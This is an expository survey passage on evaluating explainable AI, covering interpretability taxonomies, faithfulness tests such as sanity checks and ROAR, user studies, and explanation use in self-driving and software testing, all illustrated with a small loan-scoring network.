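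Mutation testing measures a test set more directly. The tester damages copies of the network and counts how many of them the tests detect. Deleting the second unit of the loan network would leave A's score at 0.8, so a test with A would miss the damage. B's score would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, turning a refusal into an approval, so a test with B would detect it. The usefulness of the count depends on whether the damage resembles faults that occur in practice.

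Fuzzing is a simpler approach that generates many altered inputs and keeps those that lead to new behaviour. TensorFuzz used it to find numerical errors and cases where a compressed network gave different outputs from the original. Finding such failures helps developers whether or not coverage is a good measure of the whole test set.

### Ji's survey and the security of explanations

*A Survey on Techniques, Applications and Security of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2019) focuses mainly on interpretability and discusses security as one of its consequences. It divides methods into ante-hoc and post-hoc, and post-hoc methods into global and local. Its ante-hoc class includes simple models, additive models and attention, but the survey doesn't discuss the doubts that later researchers raised about attention weights.

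The two surveys classify AI², a program that propagates bounds through a network to prove properties such as robustness, differently. Huang and colleagues call it a verifier, while Ji and colleagues list it among the local explanation methods. The loan example supports Huang and colleagues' classification. A range of 0.65 to 0.95 around A proves that the decision is stable, but it does not show how income and debt produced A's score.

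OpenBox, which Ji and colleagues discuss next to AI², fits the description of an explanation method better. It rewrites a network made of ReLU units as an equivalent set of linear models, one for each pattern of units being on or off. For the loan network, it would return 2·x1 − x2 for A and 3·x1 − 2·x2 for B. A verifier examines the same cases, but OpenBox presents the formula for the applicant's own case, and a person can read the weights.

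Ji and colleagues argue that explanations can make a system more secure. An attack changes what the model relies on, so a defender may detect it by comparing explanations of normal and altered inputs. Tao and colleagues identified the units in a face recognition network that respond to attributes people can recognise, then strengthened these units and weakened the others. The modified network and the original gave the same answers for normal photographs but different answers for adversarial ones, which exposed the attack.

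Attackers can use the same methods. One attack calculates a saliency map and changes only the most influential pixels, so the alteration is harder to notice. Another trains a surrogate on a secret model's outputs, finds adversarial examples for the surrogate and tries them on the original. TextBugger, which shares authors with the survey, removes words one at a time to find those that most affect a text classifier, then distorts these words in ways that people can still read. It defeated commercial services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM.

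A lender that publishes detailed explanations therefore also helps applicants who want to game the system. Withholding the explanations offers limited protection, because the surrogate attack and TextBugger need only the model's outputs. Some attacks also target the explanation, changing it without changing the model's output. Others change the output but not the explanation, so a defender who relies on comparing explanations would not notice them.

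## Doshi-Velez and Kim, Nauta, and the testing of explanations

To choose between the explanations of B's refusal, the lender has to test them. Doshi-Velez and Kim classify such tests by who takes part and what task they do. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues classify them by the property of the explanation that each test measures.

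### People and tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three kinds of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanation in their real work or in part of it. A lender could have one group of loan officers review refusals with explanations and another group review them without, then count the wrong refusals each group overturned. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using explanations written by people as a baseline.

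Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one, so lay people can take part. In forward simulation, participants receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they must find a change to the input that would produce a different output. Someone who knows that the score near B is 3·x1 − 2·x2 can do both tasks for applicants similar to B. The Shapley values of 1.5 and −1.1 add up to B's score, but nobody could work out from them that the score would be 0.6 if B's debt were 0.9.

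Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure, such as the number of rules in a list, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation, and involves no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it works best for types of model that people have already found interpretable in experiments. It may also suit immature methods, or cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

Tests further from the real task are cheaper to run, but their results are harder to apply to it. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest studying this gap with a large table that records how well each explanation method helps people with each real task. Statistical analysis could then reveal which tasks require similar explanations. The table would be expensive because each entry would require an experiment in a real application.

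Some researchers prefer tests without people for reasons other than cost. Nauta and colleagues cite the argument that simple explanations matching people's expectations do better in user studies than explanations that reflect the network more closely. People who judge an explanation only by its appearance also cannot tell whether a fault lies in the model or in the explanation. When an explanation highlights the snow in a wolf photograph, for example, the model may have relied on the snow, or the explanation may be wrong.

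### Twelve properties

Nauta and colleagues propose judging an explanation on 12 properties rather than as good or bad overall. They collected the properties from earlier work and call them the Co-12 because all the names begin with "co". The first six concern the explanation's content, the next three its presentation and the last three its user.

| Property | What it measures | Example for applicant B |
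|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Truth to the model | Whether debt affected the score as stated |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers | Whether it includes the penalty for debt above income |
| Consistency | Same explanation for identical inputs | A second run gives the same numbers |
| Continuity | Similar explanations for similar inputs | Little changes if the debt is 0.99 |
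| Contrastivity | Why this output and not another | Why A got the loan and B did not |
| Covariate complexity | Whether the features make sense to people | "Debt", not an unnamed composite score |
| Compactness | Size | Two numbers |
| Composition | Format and organisation | A sentence, table or chart |
| Confidence | Information about certainty | A margin of error for LIME's weights |
| Context | Relevance to the user's needs | Something B can act on |
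| Coherence | Agreement with prior knowledge | Debt counts against an applicant |
| Controllability | Whether the user can influence it | B can ask about a smaller debt |

Correctness and coherence correspond to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness and plausibility. Completeness consists of reasoning-completeness, which is how fully an explanation describes the model's internal workings, and output-completeness, which is how fully it accounts for the model's outputs. A surrogate model can therefore have high output-completeness but no reasoning-completeness.

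The properties can conflict. Suppose two applicants both have an income of 0.8, but one has a debt of 0.79 and the other 0.81. The loan network gives them nearly the same score, 0.81 and 0.78. The slope for debt is −1 for the first and −2 for the second, because the penalty starts when debt exceeds income. An explanation that reports these slopes is correct but not continuous, and smoothing out the jump would make it less correct.

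### What researchers actually test

Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers at 12 leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020. They found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method and recorded how each one evaluated it:

- 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, which means individual examples that looked reasonable.
- 58% used some quantitative test.
- 22% included a user study, and 23% of these studies used experts in the field.

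Only about one paper in 20 tested its explanations on experts. Most papers with quantitative tests measured one or two of the 12 properties. Coherence and output-completeness were measured most often, ahead of correctness, so researchers checked more often whether an explanation matched human expectations than whether it was true to the model.

Testing practice improved slightly over the period, as the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Nauta and colleagues did not read appendices, so they may have missed some tests.

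More recent reviews describe similar problems. In 2025 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, a review of research on recommendation systems. CSET chose these systems because they often use explanations, according to its *Key Takeaways from “Putting Explainable AI to the Test”*. It identified five approaches to evaluation: case studies, comparative evaluations, parameter tuning, surveys and operational evaluations. Researchers strongly favoured tests of correctness over tests of effectiveness.

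CSET's "correctness" differs from Nauta's. For CSET, a system is correct if its developers built it to the researchers' specifications. A system could meet a specification for short explanations, for example, even if the explanations misrepresented the model.

A literature study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory concluded that most explainable AI systems have not been validated with people. A 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, called for reusable experimental designs and standardised metrics that also account for understanding, trust and reliance. Standardisation may be difficult because, as *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) points out, the value of an explanation depends on the people who use it and their situation, whereas predictive performance has well-defined measures.

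Nauta's scheme nevertheless gives researchers a checklist. *EXCODER* (2026), which explains time-series classifiers, uses it to choose several quantitative tests. The paper tests output-completeness, for example, by keeping or deleting the parts that the explanation marks as important and checking what the model does. It assesses coherence by how well explanation methods agree, but such agreement can be weak evidence. Gradient times input and integrated gradients, for instance, agree about B only because of the form of the loan network.

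### Explanations of ruined networks

An explanation can be correct only if it depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps meet this condition by comparing maps of trained image classifiers with maps of networks that had learned nothing useful.

The model randomisation test replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down to the first layer. The data randomisation test shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network on them. This network memorised more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. If a saliency map stays the same after either change, it cannot help anyone find faults in what the network has learned.

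Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. It is an ordinary gradient method except that it sets negative gradients to zero as it passes them back through each ReLU unit.

The loan network shows how such a method can miss a change in the model. The network subtracts its second unit from the score, so the gradient reaching this unit is negative and guided backpropagation discards it. For B, the method returns 2 for income and −1 for debt, although the true slopes are 3 and −2. If the lender doubled the penalty for debt above income, the true slopes would become 4 and −3, but guided backpropagation would still return 2 and −1.

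Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. When Adebayo and colleagues took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the class, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. But the outline of the bird in their example was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network. The outline survives because both methods multiply the gradient by the picture. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so multiplying them by the gradient gives zero in any network.

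Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without a trained model. A person who sees an outlined bird may conclude that the classifier relied on the bird, even though any picture of a bird would have produced the outline.

The main objection is that the result also depends on the pictures. In an ordinary photograph of one object, a good map and a useless one may both mark the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label. In these tests, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and both it and plain gradients passed. A failure in the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed.

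Passing is also limited evidence that an explanation is correct. Nauta and colleagues call sensitivity to the model's parameters necessary but not sufficient for correctness. For example, an explanation that reversed the sign of every gradient would change whenever the network changed, but would always be wrong.

### Removing B's income and debt

Another way to test an attribution is to remove a feature and see how the score changes. Setting B's income to 0 lowers the score from 0.4 to −1.0, so by this test income contributes 1.4. Setting B's debt to 0 instead raises the score from 0.4 to 1.6, so debt contributes −1.2.

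The Shapley values of 1.5 and −1.1 each differ from the removal effects by 0.1. Gradient times input gives 2.4 and −2.0, which are off by 1.0 for income and 0.8 for debt. LIME's weights of 1.47 and −1.13 are the closest. Nauta and colleagues describe a common version of the test that measures only the correlation between the removal effects and the explanation's numbers. That version would not distinguish the methods here, because any two numbers with the right signs give a perfect correlation.

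The test favours Shapley values, because removal from the full case, with the same zero baseline, is half of their calculation. LIME has a similar advantage, since the scores to which it fits its weights include the two in this test. Other ways of removing or changing a feature give different results:

| Change to each feature | Income | Debt | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to 0 | 1.4 | −1.2 | LIME from a zero baseline |
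| Replace it with A's value | 0.6 | −0.8 | Shapley values or integrated gradients from A |
| Reduce it by 1% and multiply the effect by 100 | 2.4 | −2.0 | Gradient times input |

Each test gives a better score to the explanation that makes similar assumptions. None of the explanations is wrong about the network, so the lender has to decide which change matters to B before choosing a test. The last test suits someone who wants to know the effect of repaying 1% of the debt, and the second suits someone who wants a comparison with A.

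Removing parts of an input can also produce one unlike any in the training data, as with the applicant who has no income. A large network may respond unpredictably to a picture with half its pixels missing. If its accuracy falls, this may be because the missing pixels were important, or only because its training data had no such pictures.

### Removing features and retraining

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tries to separate these two possibilities. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the procedure:

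1. An explanation method ranks the pixels of every training and test picture by importance.
2. The researchers replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. They train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures.
4. They measure the new networks' accuracy on altered test pictures.

The new networks have trained on pictures with missing pixels, so such pictures are now familiar to them. If accuracy still falls sharply, the method has probably identified pixels that carried important information.

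On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a network trained on intact pictures had an accuracy of 76.68%. When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%. The altered pictures still contained most of the information, and the first network had failed because it had not been trained on pictures like them.

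Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which only four of 16 features were informative, and ranked the uninformative features as the most important. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as it would if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were removed.

They then tested 18 versions of saliency methods on three sets of photographs. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did no better than an edge filter and, at every level of removal, worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both combine 15 maps made from noisy copies of the picture. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the maps, and VarGrad takes their variance. The original SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring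 them, did no better than a single map.

Plain gradients therefore passed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues but failed ROAR. These results are compatible because a gradient map can depend on the network without marking the pixels most useful for training a new network.

But an explanation is supposed to describe the original network, and ROAR measures the performance of a new one. Suppose the lender's data included both debt and monthly repayments, always in the same proportion. If the network used only debt, an explanation that named debt would be correct. But once debt was removed, a new network could get the same information from the repayments, and the explanation would score poorly on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might not fall until every copy of such information is removed.

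Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show a more serious problem, which is that a method can improve its ROAR result while losing information about the network. In their example, the input is two coin tosses and the correct label is always the first toss. An explanation names either the first toss or the second, each half of the time, and ROAR removes the toss it names. Half of the inputs keep the first toss, so a retrained model can reach about 75% accuracy. If every explanation is changed to name the first toss, the retrained model can only guess, and accuracy falls to 50%. ROAR counts the lower accuracy as an improvement, although the explanation is now the same for every model.

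Song and colleagues found the same problem in real pictures. They blurred saliency maps with two standard filters, which use no information about the picture or the network. One filter improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the other in 74. ROAD, a later variant of the benchmark, was just as vulnerable, with improvements in 78 and 76 comparisons.

The shape of the removed area seems to be the cause. When Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels, a retrained network still classified 71% of the images correctly. When they removed one random rectangle of the same size, accuracy was 28%. Neither choice used any information about a network. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels that were more spread out. Some of these two methods' advantage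 may therefore come from the shape of their maps.

Nauta and colleagues see great promise in training models to score well on measures of explanation quality. This proposal calls for caution, because a model trained to do well on ROAR might learn to produce blurred maps.

### A model that hides its bias

LIME and most versions of SHAP query the model with altered inputs, and a dishonest model owner can exploit this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack and colleagues combine a biased classifier, a harmless classifier and a detector that tries to recognise altered inputs. The system uses the biased classifier for decisions about real people, but switches to the harmless one when the detector recognises an altered input.

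A lender could use the loan network to deceive an analyst in the same way. Suppose every real applicant has some income and some debt, so that a zero always indicates a test. The lender could program the network to return 0.4 for an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0, and to return 0 whenever income is 0. Shapley values with a zero baseline would then attribute 0.4 to B's income and 0 to B's debt, even though the network would penalise real applicants for their debt as before.

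Slack and colleagues tested the attack on the COMPAS data with a classifier that was biased by race. LIME and SHAP both correctly ranked race as the most important feature when the detector was poor, but neither did when it was accurate. The attack began to affect SHAP's explanations at a lower detection accuracy than LIME's, but the detector had to be very accurate to keep the bias out of SHAP's explanations completely.

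The attack requires a model owner who wants to deceive, so it provides little evidence about how often explanations are false when the owner is honest. Its success also depends on how easily the detector can distinguish altered inputs from real ones. An analyst could make this harder by using only realistic combinations of features, although the explanation may then assign importance to features that the model ignores. An auditor could also skip the explanation and compare the model's decisions on real records before and after changing only race.

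### Apartment prices

A correct explanation may still fail to help anyone. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments, registering their hypotheses before each one. A total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model.

The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features, with its calculation either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and the models' rounded predictions were the same for all but one of the test apartments. Where the predictions were the same, any difference between the four groups with a model must therefore have come from how the model was presented.

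Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The group with the visible two-feature model was best at guessing the predictions, so simplicity did improve simulatability. But this group followed the model no more closely than the group with the hidden eight-feature model. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants.

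The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the calculation stayed closer to this prediction than those who could not. A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices one tenth as high gave much the same results.

Information overload is a likely reason. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those with a visible model then corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that pointed out the unusual apartments. The disadvantage of the visible model essentially disappeared in this group, so the harm came from how people used the display.

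The results may not fully apply to experts. The participants were lay people who were paid a fixed amount, $2.50 in the first two experiments, and had nothing to lose if they were wrong. A loan officer or doctor might be more careful. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, object to using simplified tasks and people's own ratings to measure an explanation's value.

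The apartment experiments support that objection. If Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used only forward simulation, they would have concluded that the visible two-feature model was best, but that model did not help people estimate prices or correct mistakes. Participants in the first experiment also reported more confidence in it than in the hidden eight-feature model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it more closely.

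### Clinicians with explanations

Studies with clinicians come closer to application-grounded evaluation. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) is one such study, and it also summarizes several earlier results. Prinster and colleagues found that radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice with local, feature-based explanations than with global, prototype-based ones. The radiologists were largely unaware of this influence. Another study found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit.

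Explanations can also lead people to rely too much on an AI system. One earlier study found that users often accepted wrong advice unless the interface made them stop and think. Asking clinicians whether they trust a system does not reliably reveal overreliance. Gaube and colleagues found that some who said they were sceptical of AI advice still followed it.

Medical studies measure usefulness in very different ways. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists one study that asked clinicians whether explanations would help them make a more accurate diagnosis, and another that compared the accuracy of people reading medical images before and after they received AI support. The second measure is better evidence of a benefit, but it combines the effect of the AI's prediction with that of the explanation. To separate them, researchers would need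 a third condition in which clinicians receive the same prediction without an explanation. Even then, a benefit to clinicians would not be evidence that the explanation is faithful.

### Explanations as testable theories

Testing is a separate field of research with its own methods and mistakes, so a survey can reasonably give it its own class. But it is not an alternative to the other methods. A removal test needs an explanation to evaluate, and its result does not tell B why the lender refused the loan. Nauta and colleagues classify the two separately, using Guidotti's four problems for explanation methods and the Co-12 for tests.

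Intrinsically interpretable models need testing too. Nauta and colleagues report that some researchers skip evaluation because they consider their model interpretable by design. The apartment model was a linear formula, yet showing people its weights made them worse at correcting one of its mistakes. Even when a model describes its own decisions exactly, as a rule list does, researchers need an experiment to find out whether people use that description well.

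An explanation can be tested only if it contains a claim that could turn out to be false. "Income contributed 1.5" is not yet a prediction about B. Someone might take it to mean that removing B's income would lower the score by 1.5, and the removal test shows that the score falls by 1.4. A supporter of Shapley values could reply that they describe an average over different orders and were never meant to predict a single removal. The test could settle this disagreement only if both sides had first agreed on a prediction.

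In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) propose treating the explanation of a model as a scientific theory. They take their standard from constructive empiricism, a philosophy of science developed by Bas van Fraassen. It requires a theory to agree with everything people have observed, but not to be a true account of what they cannot observe.

Müller and colleagues propose combining an interpretable surrogate with a record of the black box's known inputs and outputs. The surrogate must match every output in the record, whereas an ordinary surrogate may get some of them wrong. If a new observation contradicts the surrogate, someone has to revise it and document the change. Developers, users and auditors can then take their explanations from the same record. Müller and colleagues demonstrate the idea with a program called CoBoT, which builds and updates a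 set of rules for a neural network.

Applied to the loan network's scores, the process might run as follows:

- The lender observes applicant A and proposes the rule 2·x1 − x2, which correctly gives 0.8.
- Applicant B contradicts the rule, which gives 0.6 when the network gives 0.4. The lender revises it to subtract the amount by which debt exceeds income.
- The revised rule predicts that B would score 0.52 with an income of 0.84, and a query confirms this.
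- For an applicant with no income and a debt of 1.0, the revised rule gives −2 but the network gives −1, so the lender has to revise it again.

Each version agreed with everything observed so far, but two turned out to be wrong. Müller and colleagues accept this and guarantee nothing about untried inputs. They also assume that the black box stays the same. If the lender retrained the network, the old record would describe a model no longer in use.

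Müller and colleagues require a structure that people can follow as well as agreement with the record, because a list of past applicants and their scores would also agree with the record. They use qualities such as compactness to choose between theories that fit equally well.

They do not claim to uncover the black box's real reasoning. Lee, Liu and colleagues go further and require falsifiable claims about the mechanism. The difference matters in the dispute about COMPAS, because a surrogate that uses race and one that doesn't might both match every known score. To decide between them, investigators would need the scores of people who differ in race but have the same age and criminal history.

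## Surveys that sort explanation methods by their use in engineering

Engineers need explanations for particular jobs, such as finding faults in a car before it goes on sale or while it is on the road. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, sort research on self-driving cars largely by such jobs. *XAIR* (2023), a review of 227 earlier reviews, is organized by the stages of a software project.

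### Five classes for self-driving cars

Kuznietsov and colleagues reviewed 84 papers that use explanations to make self-driving cars safer or more trustworthy, and divided them into five classes. At the time, car makers had little guidance on how to show that a neural network was safe. ISO 26262 did not cover systems that learn from data, and ISO 21448 required measurable targets for each hazard but did not specify them for AI.

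| Class | What the explanation or readable model does | Main weakness according to the review |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable design | Makes the decision itself | Designers need extensive knowledge of driving |
| Surrogate models | Imitates a black box in order to explain it | Feature attributions can be inconsistent or wrong |
| Monitoring | Checks a black box's output during operation | Takes extra computation and may miss unsafe actions |
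| Auxiliary explanations | Comes with the output, often as a heat map or attention weights | May look plausible when it is wrong |
| Validation | Generates dangerous behaviour by other road users to test the car | Too slow to use on the road |

Chaghazardi and colleagues' traffic sign classifier is an example of interpretable design. It extracts features such as colour and shape, then learns a logical rule that combines them. It withstood adversarial attacks better than other leading methods.

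Mishra and colleagues used a decision tree as a surrogate to explain the actions of a route planner. They tested it with students and experts and found that it worked better than text explanations.

For monitoring, Schmidt and colleagues trained a decision tree to imitate a planner that had learned to drive safely by trial and error. The tree can check the decisions of a black-box planner. It was easy to read and verify, but they evaluated it only on lane changes.

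The lender could monitor the loan network in a similar way. The network would still decide, but the lender would send an application to a loan officer whenever the rule "approve if 2·x1 − x2 is above 0.5" gave a different answer. If 4,800 applicants covered all combinations of income and debt evenly, the officer would receive about 100 applications, including B's. A referral would not show whether the rule or the network was wrong, and the officer would not see applications where both made the same mistake.

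An auxiliary explanation can reveal a shortcut, like the snow in the wolf photographs. Nowak and colleagues computed heat maps for a network that finds bus chargers in pictures, which helped them identify detections based on the wrong parts of the picture. They then used the maps to create more training data, which made the network more robust, although the review does not give the size of the improvement.

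The validation class contains only five papers. In one of them, Corso and Kochenderfer searched for likely failures and described them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. A formula might state that a pedestrian stops within two seconds of stepping onto the road and then walks on. An engineer can tell from it what kind of behaviour the car fails to handle. Kuznietsov and colleagues think this class deserves more attention because dangerous situations are rare and varied, so they are hard to collect by driving.

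### One heat map in several classes

The five classes are based on more than one criterion. Monitoring and validation are tasks, whereas surrogate models and auxiliary explanations are ways of producing an explanation. Nowak's heat maps were used to find and correct faults, but they are classed as auxiliary explanations because they came from the network's own calculations.

A single method can therefore turn up almost anywhere. GradCAM, one of the methods that passed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, appears in four of the five classes:

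- Under interpretable design, Yoneda and colleagues use it to locate sun glare in a picture.
- The review recommends it as a ready-made tool for surrogate explanations.
- Under monitoring, Karim and colleagues use it to explain predictions of accidents.
- Under auxiliary explanations, several teams use it to show which pixels affect how a network divides a street scene into road, cars and other objects.

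The validation class includes other kinds of heat map. The sun-glare example is especially odd under interpretable design, because the review describes every method in that class as ante-hoc. Yoneda's team trained an ordinary image network and applied GradCAM afterwards, so the explanation is post-hoc as the earlier surveys use the term.

This overlap does little harm if the reader wants to know what engineers have tried for a given purpose, but it does mean that a method's class gives no information about its quality. Kuznietsov and colleagues credit monitoring with greatly improving perceived safety, yet none of the monitoring papers they reviewed included a user study. None of the papers on auxiliary explanations did either, while seven papers in the other two large classes did, by the review's count.

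Fairness research has a similar gap between purpose and evidence. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024) identifies seven typical claims in 175 articles about how explainable AI benefits fairness, and finds that many are vague or poorly matched to what explanation methods can do.

### SafeX

Kuznietsov and colleagues propose a framework, SafeX, that combines the classes in one car. A self-driving system usually has a perception module that detects objects, a planning module that chooses a path and a control module that steers and brakes. SafeX adds an explainable monitoring system that answers the user's questions with information from the modules and checks each module's output for safety. The framework leaves out validation, which engineers complete before the car is in use.

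In one variant, all three modules are black boxes. A heat map shows which pixels led to a detection, and a surrogate estimates how surrounding conditions affect the detector's errors. A concept bottleneck model checks whether the detected pedestrians are plausible, and a decision tree like Schmidt's checks the planned path.

In the other variant, the modules themselves are readable. The planner, for example, searches a small tree of manoeuvres such as changing lanes, so an engineer can see which alternatives it evaluated. Developers can combine the two variants by keeping a readable module as a fallback for when the monitor rejects a black box's output.

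With several layers, one may catch a fault that another misses. If two monitors each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. But if fog makes both miss the same faults, they may still miss 10%. The benefit of SafeX therefore depends on how much the layers' mistakes differ. The mistakes in two heat maps of the same network are unlikely to be independent. SafeX is a conceptual design, and the review reports no test of it in a car or a simulator.

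### XAIR and the stages of development

*XAIR* divides a software project into requirements, design, implementation, evaluation and deployment, and asks what an explanation adds to each stage.

During the first stage, developers establish who needs the explanation, what it must explain and under what conditions. A picture on a screen may be a poor choice for a driver, for instance, because it draws attention away from the traffic. If the organisation already has a trained model, developers can use a post-hoc method instead of replacing it. If it has no model yet, they can more easily choose an interpretable one.

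The design stage consists of choosing an explanation method and designing the interface that presents it. The developers then implement the design, often with existing software libraries. *XAIR* recommends starting the evaluation with automatic measures, which take little effort, then testing with lay users and finally with experts in the real setting. These are the three kinds of evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe, arranged as successive steps.

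The stages are useful for planning a project but do little to classify the methods, because nearly all the methods belong to the design stage. *XAIR* therefore also sorts them into feature importance, white-box models, examples and visual methods. Its white-box class includes both decision trees that imitate a neural network and neural networks with attention layers. Guidotti and colleagues would separate these, because such a tree explains an existing black box, while an attention layer is part of a new model.

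Arranging the literature by stage shows that deployment receives very little attention, while about 44% of the 227 reviews concentrate on the design of explanation methods. For deployment, *XAIR* relies on Bhatt and colleagues, who interviewed fifty people about how organisations use explanations. They found that most deployed explanations went to data scientists rather than to the people affected by the model. The data scientists mainly wanted to debug models, detect changes in the data after release, communicate predictions to outsiders and comply with regulations.

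Schmidt uses his tree to check individual decisions, but monitoring can also detect changes in the data. For example, a data scientist at the lender might notice that debt now contributes twice as much to the average score as it did last year, and investigate whether the applicants have changed or someone has started recording debt in a different unit.

Practical details can affect whether anyone uses an explanation. *XAIR* describes a cybersecurity project whose developers put the explanations in a collapsible menu inside another program. The analysts rarely opened the menu, and the explanations took too long to generate.

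More recent surveys, including *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Software Development Lifecycle*, also sort by stage. A mapping study by Le and Le adds the type of user as a second criterion. It covers AI tools that help people develop software, so its stages describe where engineers use the AI, whereas the stages in *XAIR* describe how engineers build it.

### From a heat map to a failed test

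Leong, Keoh and Li (2024), in *The State of Post-Hoc Local XAI Techniques for Image Processing*, argue that manufacturers can use explanations to predict failures during testing and to diagnose accidents. Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *XMutant*, measured a benefit during testing. They compared their program, which uses explanations to decide how to alter a test input, with DeepJanus, which alters inputs at random.

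One of their test systems was a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.99% accuracy. For a picture of a 3 that the network classifies correctly, XMutant works as follows:

1. It redraws the digit as a set of curves, whose shape depends on a few control points. The 3 in the published example has 13.
2. An explanation method such as GradCAM++, a variant of GradCAM, produces a heat map with values between 0 and 1.
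3. The program groups the pixels around the control points and gives each point a weight.
4. It picks a point at random, favouring those with high weights, and moves it towards the centre of the heat around it.
5. It gives the new digit to the network. If the answer is still 3, it repeats the procedure, up to 1,000 times.

The weight of control point k is

wₖ = Σᵢ H(pᵢ) / max(1, dᵢ)

where H(pᵢ) is the heat at pixel pᵢ and dᵢ is the pixel's distance from the control point. A pixel with a heat of 0.8 at a distance of 4 adds 0.2, while one with a heat of 0.3 at a distance of 1 adds 0.3. Points close to the heat are therefore more likely to move.

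The loan network shows why such guidance can save time. At applicant A, the slope is 2 for income and −1 for debt, so a program guided by the size of the slopes would change income twice as often as debt. Lowering A's income in steps of 0.05 leads to a refusal after three steps, while raising A's debt in steps of the same size takes five.

XMutant alters film reviews by replacing an important word with a synonym or adding a synonym after it, for example turning "promptly" into "promptly and quickly". The aim is to change whether the network classifies a review as positive without changing the review's meaning.

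In the driving test, the input is a road in a simulator. XMutant computes a heat map for every camera frame and measures how much each map differs from the one before. According to earlier research, large differences indicate that the network is driving badly. XMutant therefore tends to choose sections of road where the maps change most, bends the road there and runs the drive again. The car fails the test if it leaves the road.

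Chen and colleagues started only from inputs that the networks had handled correctly. The table shows the largest gains over DeepJanus. XMutant found the additional failures within half the permitted attempts.

| System | Starting inputs | Attempts allowed per input | Additional failures | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 174 | 100 | up to 208% | up to 3 times as fast |
| Handwritten digits | 1,977 | 1,000 | up to 125% | up to 7 times as fast |
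| Simulated driving | 55 | 30 | up to 27% | up to 2 times as fast |

### How many of the failures are faults

Misclassifying an altered digit is a fault only if people can still read the original digit. Chen and colleagues asked human assessors to judge a sample of the altered inputs. The assessors considered about 90% valid, but thought only about 70% still belonged to the original class. In the other cases, the network's new answer may have been correct.

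XMutant would probably still find more real failures than DeepJanus on digits after this correction. A gain of 125% means that XMutant finds 225 failures for every 100 that DeepJanus finds. If 70% of the 225 are real, about 158 remain, which is 58% more than DeepJanus's 100 even if all of those are real. Driving doesn't need the correction, because the simulator shows directly that the car has left the road. But the gain was smallest for driving, the only one of the three systems in which a failure could kill someone.

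The figures in the table are the best results from several versions of the program, which differed in the explanation method and in how they used the heat map. A test team that picked a version without trying the others might gain less.

The result shows that heat maps contain information that helps to find failures, but not that they are faithful. With SmoothGrad, one of the explanation methods used for film reviews, XMutant uses only the size of each word's gradient, so an explanation with every sign reversed would lead to the same tests.

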